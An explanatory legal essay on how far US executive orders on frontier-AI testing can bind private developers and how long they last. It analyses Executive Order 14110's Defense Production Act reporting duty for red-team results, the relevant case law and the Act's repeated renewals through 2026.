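# Legal reach and durability of US executive orders on AI testing

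## What an executive order can require, and of whom

An executive order is a signed, published directive from the president of the United States, addressed mainly to federal agencies. Between 2023 and 2026, presidents made most federal policy on testing advanced AI models through executive orders because Congress had passed no testing law. The policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and in particular red-team testing, a structured search for a model's flaws and dangerous capabilities. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 to make developers report their test results to the government. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which offered developers a voluntary arrangement for testing before release.

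An executive order binds a private company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president power over that company, and a later president can revoke it by signing another order. Courts worked out the details in cases about steel mills, grants to cities, vaccines and tariffs rather than AI.

### Orders and the officials they address

No statute properly defines executive orders or gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the research service that advises Congress, traces the practice back to George Washington, who asked the heads of departments for an account of their affairs. An order has the force of law only if it draws on a power granted to the president by Article II of the Constitution, which sets up the presidency, or delegated by Congress. A proclamation or memorandum that rests on the same power usually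 has the same effect as an executive order.

Under an order that President Kennedy signed in 1962, the Office of Management and Budget circulates a draft executive order among the agencies, the Justice Department reviews its form and legality, and the president signs it. Presidents have skipped the circulation and review without legal consequence. An order requires no public comment or vote, which is much of its appeal.

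Most instructions in an executive order begin with an official's title and the word "shall". Congress gives many regulatory powers to named officials and agencies, and the president, as head of the executive branch, directs how they use those powers. The president's own constitutional powers lie mostly in military and foreign affairs. President Truman could desegregate the armed forces as their commander in chief, but a president almost always needs a statute to require something of a private firm inside the United States.

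### How a duty reaches a private firm

A legal duty reaches a firm in steps. Congress enacts a statute that gives the president a power (the order's statutory hook). The president invokes that power in an order and usually delegates it to a cabinet secretary. The secretary's department then issues a regulation or a direct demand, and a firm that disobeys faces whatever penalty the statute sets.

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct, fund and question industry for national defense, is an example of this sequence. Congress authorized the president to make firms put defense contracts ahead of other business, and to allocate materials and facilities. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump found by executive order that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria for scarce and essential materials, and delegated the power over food supply contracts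 to the Secretary of Agriculture, who could then apply it to meat processors. Any penalty for defying the secretary would have come from the Act, since a president cannot create a fine or a crime by order.

A private firm has no duty to comply with an executive order unless a statute supports the order and an agency has issued a rule or a demand under that statute. Executive Order 14110 drew lawyers' attention because President Biden relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, to seek disclosures from private developers. *The AI Executive Order* (2023), a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster to its clients, singled out those disclosures and described most of the order as ordinary instructions to officials.

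The government can also impose requirements on firms as a customer, by writing them into its contracts. Companies that want the business accept them. Fines aren't needed to enforce these requirements, because a firm stands to lose the contract, but the agency still needs authority from Congress to impose them.

### What the closing clauses do

Nearly every modern executive order ends with the same few provisions. They are in section 5 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under that section, the order does not impair the authority that law already grants to an agency or its head. Officials must carry the order out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". The order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officers.

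The president has thus permitted officials not to carry out an instructed step if they find that a statute forbids it or that Congress has provided no money for it. The clause on rights prevents companies and citizens from suing to make an agency meet a deadline in the order. Someone whom the order harms can still sue under a statute or the Constitution, which the clause cannot override.

Judges have given the words "consistent with applicable law" very different weight. The clause helped the government in *Trump v. American Federation of Government Employees* (2025), where the Supreme Court lifted a lower court's block on an order telling agencies to prepare large-scale staff cuts. The Court found the order itself likely lawful and took no view on the agencies' actual plans. Justice Sotomayor concurred, noting that the clause told agencies to plan within the law and that no plan was yet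 before the Court. Justice Jackson dissented, noting that the trial judge had studied the evidence and found this language at odds with what agencies were doing.

The same words did not save the order at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *City & County of San Francisco v. Donald Trump* (2018). In January 2017 President Trump had directed two cabinet members to make "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, ineligible for federal grants. The command itself included the phrase "to the extent consistent with law", and the usual savings clause appeared at the end of the order. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states, still read the order as directing the withholding of money that Congress had appropriated without any such condition, and held the order unconstitutional. A district judge reviewing a similar order from 2025 (decision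 published on FindLaw) likewise held that the savings clause did not shield it from review. The clause seems to give more protection to an order that calls for plans than to one that specifies a result.

### Youngstown and the source of the power

When someone disputes a president's power to act, judges turn to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills before a strike could shut them down. The steel companies sued and won. Justice Black wrote for the majority that a president's authority must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

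Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the case, which Richards sets out in detail. Jackson sorted presidential acts by how they stand toward Congress:

- **Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it combines the powers of the office with everything Congress can delegate. Judges start from a strong presumption that the act is valid.
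- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where much depends on circumstances. Long acquiescence can help. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915) the Supreme Court upheld the president's practice of reserving public land, partly because Congress had let at least 252 earlier orders stand.
- **The act conflicts with the express or implied will of Congress.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb", and the act survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

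Jackson placed the steel seizure in the category where presidential power is at its lowest ebb. Congress had enacted procedures for seizing plants, and Truman had used none of them. In 1947 Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. The Ninth Circuit put the order on sanctuary cities in the same category, citing the many bills with the same aim that Congress had considered but not passed. Congress has considered AI testing bills too, so if a president ordered private firms to run tests with no statute to cite, challengers would probably make the same argument.

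Jackson thought his grouping was over-simplified, and the Supreme Court later described a spectrum from explicit authorization to explicit prohibition. Most modern orders cite some statute, so the argument is then about what the statute means.

### Who can sue, and when

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and lets injured people challenge what agencies do. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the Act, so nobody can use the Act to challenge an executive order directly. Challengers instead sue the officials who carry out the order, and can argue that an official's action violates the governing statute or that the order exceeds the president's constitutional power. The law review article *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, which looks back on the rush of lawsuits in early 2017, proposes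 a framework that borrows from administrative law and identifies where presidential action calls for different treatment.

A plaintiff also needs standing: a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. San Francisco had standing because the order put at risk federal funds that made up about $1.2 billion of its $9.6 billion yearly budget. The government argued that it might never enforce the order against the city. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument because the city already had to choose between changing its policies and risking the money. A dispute must also be ripe, meaning developed enough for a ruling. The majority found the case ripe, but the dissenting judge would have waited.

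A challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act must usually also be directed at a final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either fixes rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Final regulations meet this test, and a written demand backed by a penalty normally would, but proposed regulations and draft standards do not. An AI developer that objects to an order will therefore often have to wait for the agency to act on it. If the government only invites a developer to take part in testing, and the developer can decline without consequences, the developer probably has no injury that a court could remedy.

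### How judges read the statute

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, established in 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading of a statute for themselves, including when an agency stretches an old statute to cover a new technology. They may give weight to the agency's view if its reasoning persuades them, but they need not defer to it.

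Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly grant wide discretion, and presidents have won cases where it has. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a proclamation that barred entry to many nationals of certain countries. The immigration statute let the president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" for as long as he thought necessary if he found that their entry would be detrimental. The Court concluded that the statute's text showed deference to the president in every clause, and it refused to examine his reasons closely. Richards cautions that the case involved national security and foreign affairs, and that a purely domestic order may receive less deference.

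Under the major questions doctrine, by contrast, judges expect Congress to have clearly granted any power of vast economic and political significance that the executive branch claims. A phrase that could merely be stretched to cover the power is not enough. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in 2022 to reject a workplace safety rule that would have required vaccination or testing for 84 million workers, and in 2023 to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. There is no fixed threshold for what counts as major. Requiring a few AI developers to hand over test results would be a small burden compared with either example, while a licensing system for all new models would be easier to describe as major.

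### The contractor vaccine mandate

In September 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14042, which directed agencies to put a clause into new and renewed contracts requiring companies to follow Covid-19 safety guidance from a federal task force. The task force then wrote guidance that required vaccination for employees who worked on a covered contract or shared a workplace with someone who did. The guidance became binding when the acting budget director determined that vaccination would improve economy and efficiency in federal contracting.

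The COVID-19 vaccine mandate for federal contractors relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which Congress passed to end waste in government purchasing. The act lets the president "prescribe policies and directives" that the president considers necessary to carry it out. Seven states and a builders' trade association sued, and a federal district judge in Georgia blocked the mandate nationwide.

In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, agreed that the mandate was probably unlawful. Judge Grant wrote that the president may direct officials in carrying out the Act's provisions, but only to do things they have authority to do. The Act has well over a hundred sections on matters such as bidding and contract awards, and Grant found nothing in them that lets every agency set health standards for the workforce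 of every contractor. The government relied on the Act's opening statement of purpose, which promises an "economical and efficient" system. Grant answered that a purpose clause helps judges interpret powers but cannot create one.

Grant added that needless conditions reduce the number of bidders, which conflicts with the Act's repeated aim of full and open competition. When Congress wants to use purchasing to pursue some other policy, it passes a law for that purpose, as it did in 2018 when it let agencies refuse contractors that fail certain cybersecurity qualifications. The opinion also invoked the major questions doctrine. The court narrowed the injunction because it found nationwide relief too broad, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court imposed a general limit on such broad injunctions. A firm that wants protection from an order may now have to sue in its own name or through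 an association.

Other judges have read the Procurement Act far more broadly. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order that made contractors follow wage and price standards because the order had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The same court called this test lenient in *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003) and upheld an order even though it might raise the government's costs. But in 1996 the court had struck down President Clinton's order against contracting with employers who permanently replaced strikers.

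The Ninth Circuit upheld the vaccine mandate in April 2023. Three other appeals courts had already ruled the other way, as Mayer Brown's *In Conflict with Earlier Decisions from 5th, 6th, and 11th Circuits* (2023) notes. The Ninth Circuit declined to apply the major questions doctrine, Morrison Foerster reported.

The Supreme Court never settled the conflict. President Biden rescinded the order on May 9, 2023, less than three weeks after the Ninth Circuit's decision. That December the Ninth Circuit vacated its opinion because the case was moot, meaning that no live dispute remained (*Mayes v. Biden*, FindLaw). The reach of the Procurement Act still depends on where a challenger sues. A president who wanted to make AI testing a condition of federal contracts could cite *Kahn*, and would have the most trouble in the Eleventh Circuit. A testing requirement that covered only models the government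 was buying would fit the Act better than the vaccination requirement did, because agencies may specify how the products they buy must perform.

### The emergency tariffs

The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) concerned a much larger claim of power. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat may, among other things, "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to impose tariffs of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. Successive orders raised the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%. Small businesses and twelve states sued.

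On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts noted for the majority that the provision contains nine verbs, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", but does not mention duties or taxes. A tariff is a tax, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Its reading would also have made the Act partly unconstitutional, because the same words cover exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. No earlier president had interpreted the Act as authorizing tariffs in the half century since it was passed.

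Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that it applies with particular force to Congress's power over money, and that neither emergencies nor foreign affairs exempted these tariffs from it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Gorsuch replied in a separate opinion that their use of "context" closely resembled the doctrine. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, would not have applied the doctrine in foreign affairs cases. A future challenger therefore cannot count on five votes for the doctrine in every case, but may not need them if the statute's text gives the order little support.

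The majority also distinguished two earlier cases that presidents had won. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Court had let a president charge license fees on imported oil under a trade law. Roberts distinguished that law because Congress had told the president to take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and had mentioned duties in nearby text. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) had upheld the suspension of private claims against Iran. Roberts considered that decision exceedingly narrow and unrelated to tariffs.

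The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant, and that seems right for AI as well. The argument about taxes doesn't apply to a testing or reporting duty, which raises no revenue, and the Court expressly declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. But the Court's method of matching the thing demanded to particular words in the statute does apply. A president who cites a power to obtain information has a stronger legal basis for asking a developer for existing test results than for ordering new tests or forbidding a release.

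Winning also took time, because the lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs, which stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president then responded with a new executive order, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Kavanaugh had suggested in dissent that other trade statutes could support most of the same tariffs. Companies may thus be subject to an order for a year or so before a court finds it unlawful, and then face a similar demand on a different legal basis.

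### How each instrument ends

An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or a president or Congress acts against it. A president can revoke an order by issuing another, without a vote or stated reasons. For example, President George H. W. Bush ordered contractors in April 1992 to post notices about union membership, and President Clinton revoked the order the following February. President George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and the D.C. court upheld it in *Chao*. That ruling did not prevent President Obama from revoking the order in January 2009, ten days into his term.

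Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power, though the president may veto the bill. It can also make an order last by writing its content into a statute or ratifying it afterwards. In *United States v. Alaska* (1997), the Supreme Court found that Congress, in admitting Alaska as a state, had ratified a 1923 order creating a petroleum reserve, regardless of any doubts about the president's original authority.

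Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies did under it. When President Obama revoked two of President Bush's orders on rulemaking, he also instructed agency heads to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented those orders. How easily an agency can comply depends on the form of its earlier work. Guidance, which explains an agency's views or recommends a practice without binding anyone, is easy to withdraw because the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires no public comment to issue or change it.

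A final rule is harder to remove. Agencies normally make binding regulations by notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a proposal, take public comments and issue a final text with reasons. To repeal the rule, an agency must repeat this procedure, which commonly takes a year or more. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), it must also acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, and a court can restore the old rule if the reasons are poor. A proposed rule has none of this protection, because the agency can withdraw it or leave it unfinished.

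Congress can overturn a new rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets both chambers disapprove a recent regulation by simple majority, without the usual risk of a Senate filibuster. The president must still sign the resolution, so the procedure works mainly after a change of party in the White House, against rules from the last months of the previous administration. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law.

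A statute is more durable than any of these. No president can amend or repeal one, and in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the president even the power to cancel individual items in a spending law. Repeal takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Some statutes, including the Defense Production Act, have sunset clauses and expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. Congress had reauthorized the Act 53 times by 2023, by Morrison Foerster's count, and a reporting duty based on it also depends on the next renewal.

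## The 2023 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In section 4.2, he told the Secretary of Commerce to make private companies report on their most powerful models, including the results of red-team tests, citing the Defense Production Act (DPA) as his authority. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce finalized its proposed regulation for collecting the reports.

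### What Commerce had to require

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the secretary 90 days to impose the duty. The duty's stated aim was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The word "availability" ties the duty to the DPA, which is mostly about making sure the country can get the goods it needs. The drafters cited the Act as a whole and did not name section 705, the provision that lets the president demand information.

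The duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, are trained on broad data and work across a wide range of contexts. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A developer could not avoid the duty by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, because the definition included models with safeguards.

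These companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about three subjects:

- **Training.** Current and planned work to train, develop or produce such models, and the physical and digital security around it.
- **Model weights.** Who owns and holds the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), and how the company protects them.
- **Red-team testing.** How the models performed in tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests had revealed.

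Only the last of these concerned testing. Anyone, including an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had a separate duty to report its existence, location and total computing power.

Section 4.2(b) let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and clusters were large enough to be reported, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the secretary decided, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. It also covered clusters in a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Morrison Foerster calculated that about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that capacity.

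Morrison Foerster also noticed a mismatch in the drafting. The interim threshold for models depended only on computing power and data, but the required disclosures concerned only dual-use foundation models, which the order defined partly by their capabilities. The firm thought the drafters had probably assumed that every model above the threshold would meet the definition. A developer with a large model that was poor at dangerous tasks might have argued that it had nothing to report. The firm also expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds.

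The remaining clauses of section 4.2 dealt with cloud computing and relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which later featured in the tariff litigation, together with a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented computing power to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The reports would have identified at least the customer and the training run, but the order did not require cloud providers to submit test results. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to check their customers' identities.

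### Reporting a test and running one

Biden did not order any company to test a model. The clause on red-team testing worked differently before and after the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, issued guidance on how to run such tests.

Before NIST's guidance, a company had to hand over "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, could find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, could be used to influence real or virtual events, and could replicate or spread itself. The words "any" and "has conducted" refer to tests already done, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report on it.

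Once NIST had issued guidance, the company would report its model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". Section 4.1 directed NIST only to establish guidelines "to enable developers" to conduct such tests. Guidelines of that kind are not binding, although the reporting language could be read to assume that every covered developer would run the tests. The order set no minimum amount of testing and no passing score. It also gave Commerce no power to delay a release, so section 4.2 did not prevent a developer from releasing a model the day after reporting alarming results.

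Biden also did not use section 4.2 to obtain models for the government's own tests. Companies had to report who held the model weights, but did not have to hand them over. What the government learned under section 4.2 therefore depended on tests that developers had chosen to run. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, and to consult private laboratories "as appropriate".

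This gave companies a reason to test less, because those that tested thoroughly had more to disclose. The effect was probably small for the leading developers, many of which had already voluntarily agreed to disclose safety and security information. A new entrant without such commitments might have had more reason to leave a sensitive question untested.

Commerce started collecting information. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, most importantly safety test results. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which surveys defense-related industries for the government, referred to a pilot survey it had run earlier that year. Section 705 lets companies request confidential treatment for their answers, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how complete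 the reports were.

### The wording of section 705

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) authorizes the president to obtain information from any person, not only defense contractors, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" (U.S. Code). The president may also require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The president may demand whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," for enforcing or administering the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that officials may use the power to gather information for studies of how well American industry can meet defense needs.

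Congress attached two conditions to this power. The president must issue regulations ensuring that officials use it only after a competent authority has defined the "scope and purpose" of the inquiry and officials are assured that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. The second condition would have been easy to meet in 2023, since developers kept most details of their training runs and safety tests to themselves.

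If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705 or an order under it requires commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. In 1992, Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000. A company that can afford to train a frontier model could easily pay the higher amount, but a contempt order or a prison term for an executive would be more serious. Under section 706, the government can also seek an injunction against a violation.

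The confidentiality rule covers information that the president considers confidential or that its supplier asks to keep confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company executive who willfully refuses to report.

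How far the power reaches depends heavily on what "national defense" means. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), a report on a bill to amend the Act, reproduces the current definition. The definition covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". It also includes certain emergency preparedness activities and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress added that last phrase in 2003, in the same law that added industry studies to section 705.

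### The argument for the duty

The Biden administration held that the DPA authorized the reports. The best support for this view is the wording of section 705. Congress let the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate", a looser standard than "necessary" alone, and left that judgment to the president's discretion. Courts still respect an express grant of discretion, as the Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Hawaii*.

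The statute also expressly authorizes this kind of demand, unlike the statute used for the tariffs in *Learning Resources*. Section 705 covers obtaining information, requiring reports and inspecting records, and section 4.2(a) required nothing else. The Supreme Court has long been lenient about such demands. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), it upheld an order that made companies file reports with the Federal Trade Commission, holding that a demand is proper if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite and seeks reasonably relevant information.

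The definition of national defense also helps the government justify the reporting duty. A model that can find and exploit software flaws automatically is obviously relevant to protecting power grids and other critical infrastructure. A model that helps non-experts make biological weapons is a concern for homeland security and emergency preparedness. Morrison Foerster notes that emergency preparedness includes measures to prepare for or minimize the effects of a hazard on the civilian population. Finding out which models have these abilities could count as such a measure.

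Presidents of both parties have used the DPA well beyond weapons production. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) mentions uses from missile production to deliveries of baby formula. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to coal-fired power plants. President Trump had justified such spending with formal findings that natural gas capacity and grid equipment were essential to defense. If transmission lines in Virginia serve the national defense, the most capable AI systems would seem to as well.

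This practice is weaker evidence than it first appears. Most of the energy projects involved subsidies, which their recipients had no reason to challenge in court. The definition explicitly names energy production but does not mention AI or software. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, also objects that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries.

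Industrial surveys are a closer precedent. Commerce uses them to learn about suppliers, capacity and bottlenecks in industries that matter to the military. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities to find out what was holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) for defense, according to Newsroom America. The government could present the AI reports as a survey of another industry the military was coming to depend on. To plan for that dependence, officials would want to know how much computing power exists, whether the models work reliably and whether a foreign government could steal them.

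### The argument against it

Republican members of Congress and free-market groups objected that Biden had used a law about wartime production to regulate a new technology. A week after the signing, the law firm Morrison Foerster predicted that attention would turn to whether the president could compel these disclosures, but it took no position on the question.

The most serious objection is that the reports had no connection with administering the DPA. Section 705 is a supporting provision, and information collected under it must serve "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. The rest of the Act lets the president put defense contracts first in line, allocate scarce materials, finance production and make agreements with industry. Biden did none of these things for AI in section 4.2(a). On this view, the reports' real purpose was to monitor the safety of commercial products, a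 task Congress had not assigned to anyone.

The government could answer that a president needs information before deciding whether to use the other powers. The Congressional Research Service similarly says of section 705 in general that effective use of the DPA may require a detailed understanding of industry. If the Pentagon were considering priority orders for a model that finds flaws in military software, it would want to know which companies had such a model, how well the model performed and how securely each company stored the weights. Several of the disclosures in section 4.2(a) would help.

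Other disclosures fit the Act less well. Results on self-replication, or on a model's ability to influence events, reveal little about an industry's capacity to supply the military and mainly concern the danger a model poses to the public. The government could still argue that a model prone to spreading itself would be an unreliable product for defense, or that influence operations threaten homeland security, but both arguments are further removed from the Act's subject. A judge who considered each disclosure separately might uphold the requirements on computing clusters, security and cyber capabilities but reject others.

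Critics can also distinguish a survey, which has a defined set of questions and an end, from a permanent reporting system. Section 4.2(a) required information "on an ongoing basis", including about plans. Congress required officials to define the scope and purpose of an "investigation, inspection, or inquiry" in advance, which suggests that it had discrete inquiries in mind.

However, section 705 also authorizes reports and record-keeping by regulation, and those words would add little if every demand had to be a one-time questionnaire. The Act's history helps explain them. In 1950 the DPA had seven titles and let the president fix wages and set price ceilings. Price control depends on a steady flow of data from businesses. Only three of the titles remain, and the Act no longer authorizes price control. The reporting power has kept most of its original breadth, but it now supports fewer powers.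 A challenger could argue that "the administration of this chapter" therefore covers fewer kinds of information than it did in 1950.

The major questions doctrine would also help a challenger somewhat. Biden had said that no government in the world had ever done anything more significant about the safety and security of AI. A White House spokesperson told *MIT Technology Review* that the mandate would apply to all future commercial models in the United States, which is much broader than the interim thresholds. Opposing lawyers would quote both statements. Still, courts look mainly at what the government requires, and confidential reports from a small number of developers are a modest burden.

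Developers could also have objected that the duty compelled speech, but that argument is weaker. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and a mandatory report is arguably speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Those reports required companies to express views on controversial subjects, and the state published them. Most of the disclosures in section 4.2(a) were factual and went to the government in confidence. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to an investment manager's duty to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and compared that duty to the many disclosures the government needs to function.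 Developers would have had the best chance of challenging the request about influencing events, which comes closest to political speech.

Frontier developers would also worry about trade secrets, since a leak of their training plans or security arrangements could help competitors or foreign spies. Section 705 offers some protection by making willful disclosure a crime. But the president can lift that protection after making a finding about national defense, and the statute does not clearly address sharing among agencies. The companies were to report to "the Federal Government", not only to Commerce. Until 1992, section 705 barred agencies from sharing most old price-control data with each other, so Congress evidently knew how to restrict such sharing.

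In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a statutory promise of confidentiality. A company has a much weaker claim if it knows in advance that the government may disclose the information. A trade-secret objection would therefore more likely have led to tighter handling rules, or to compensation after a leak, than to a ruling that Commerce could not ask for the information.

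### Why no court decided, and who would probably have won

No court ever ruled on the question. The companies most affected had little reason to fight the government over information that many of them had already offered to share. The regulation that would have made reporting routine was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order, so it was not a final agency action that anyone could challenge. A developer could have refused to answer the 2024 survey and fought the resulting subpoena, but it would have risked criminal penalties and, whatever the outcome, looked bad for withholding safety information.

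The government would probably have won a case about a one-time request for existing test results. Section 705 covers almost any kind of information, leaves much to the president's discretion and expressly allows studies of industry. At least the cyber and security items also have a plausible link to defense. A permanent system of safety reporting would have been a closer case, because the government would have had to explain year after year which function of the DPA the reports served. Its position would have been weaker still if officials had used the reports to press companies to delay or change their models, since the Act gives no such power.

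Section 705 probably would not have authorized a duty to run new tests. The statute lets the president obtain information, and requiring a company to conduct experiments it would not otherwise conduct goes beyond that. The nearest textual support is the power to inspect "property". The government might argue that a model is property and that examining it is inspection. That argument would at most let officials test a model themselves, and Biden did not make it.

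### An Act that keeps expiring

Even if a court had upheld the duty, it would have depended on a statute that Congress must keep renewing. The DPA has had a sunset clause since 1950. Section 705, which contains the information power, is subject to that clause, although its wording seems to protect the power against a lapse by extending it "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter". The Congressional Research Service's list of the four exempt sections includes those on voluntary agreements with industry and on foreign investment, but not section 705.

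It is unclear how these provisions fit together. A government lawyer would argue that the two additional years must have some effect, and that Congress intended officials to keep collecting information after the main powers ended. A developer's lawyer would answer that a section cannot operate after it terminates. The Act is clearer about earlier violations. Under section 706, a provision's expiry does not defeat a prosecution or lawsuit over a violation that came before it, so a company that ignored a valid demand could not escape liability by waiting for the sunset date.

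A 2018 law kept the Act in force until September 30, 2025. Congress did not renew it in time, and most of its provisions lapsed in October and November. The previous lapse was more than 30 years earlier, from October 1990 to August 1991. The funding law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 revived the Act until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, through the annual defense authorization act.

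The next extension came in H.R. 6500, which began as a bill on duty-free imports from Africa. The Senate replaced its text with a temporary funding law and a long list of extensions, as the Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows. In the Senate's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), section 2004 moves the expiry of the DPA from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House cleared it 370–48, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). President Trump signed it on September 2, as announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (White House, 2026).

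On October 22, three weeks after the old expiry date, Trump used the Act again. His memorandum authorized the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to buy and finance petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026). *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) describes his finding that shortfalls in energy production posed a risk to national defense. Under the Senate's text, the Act needs another renewal by December 11, 2026.

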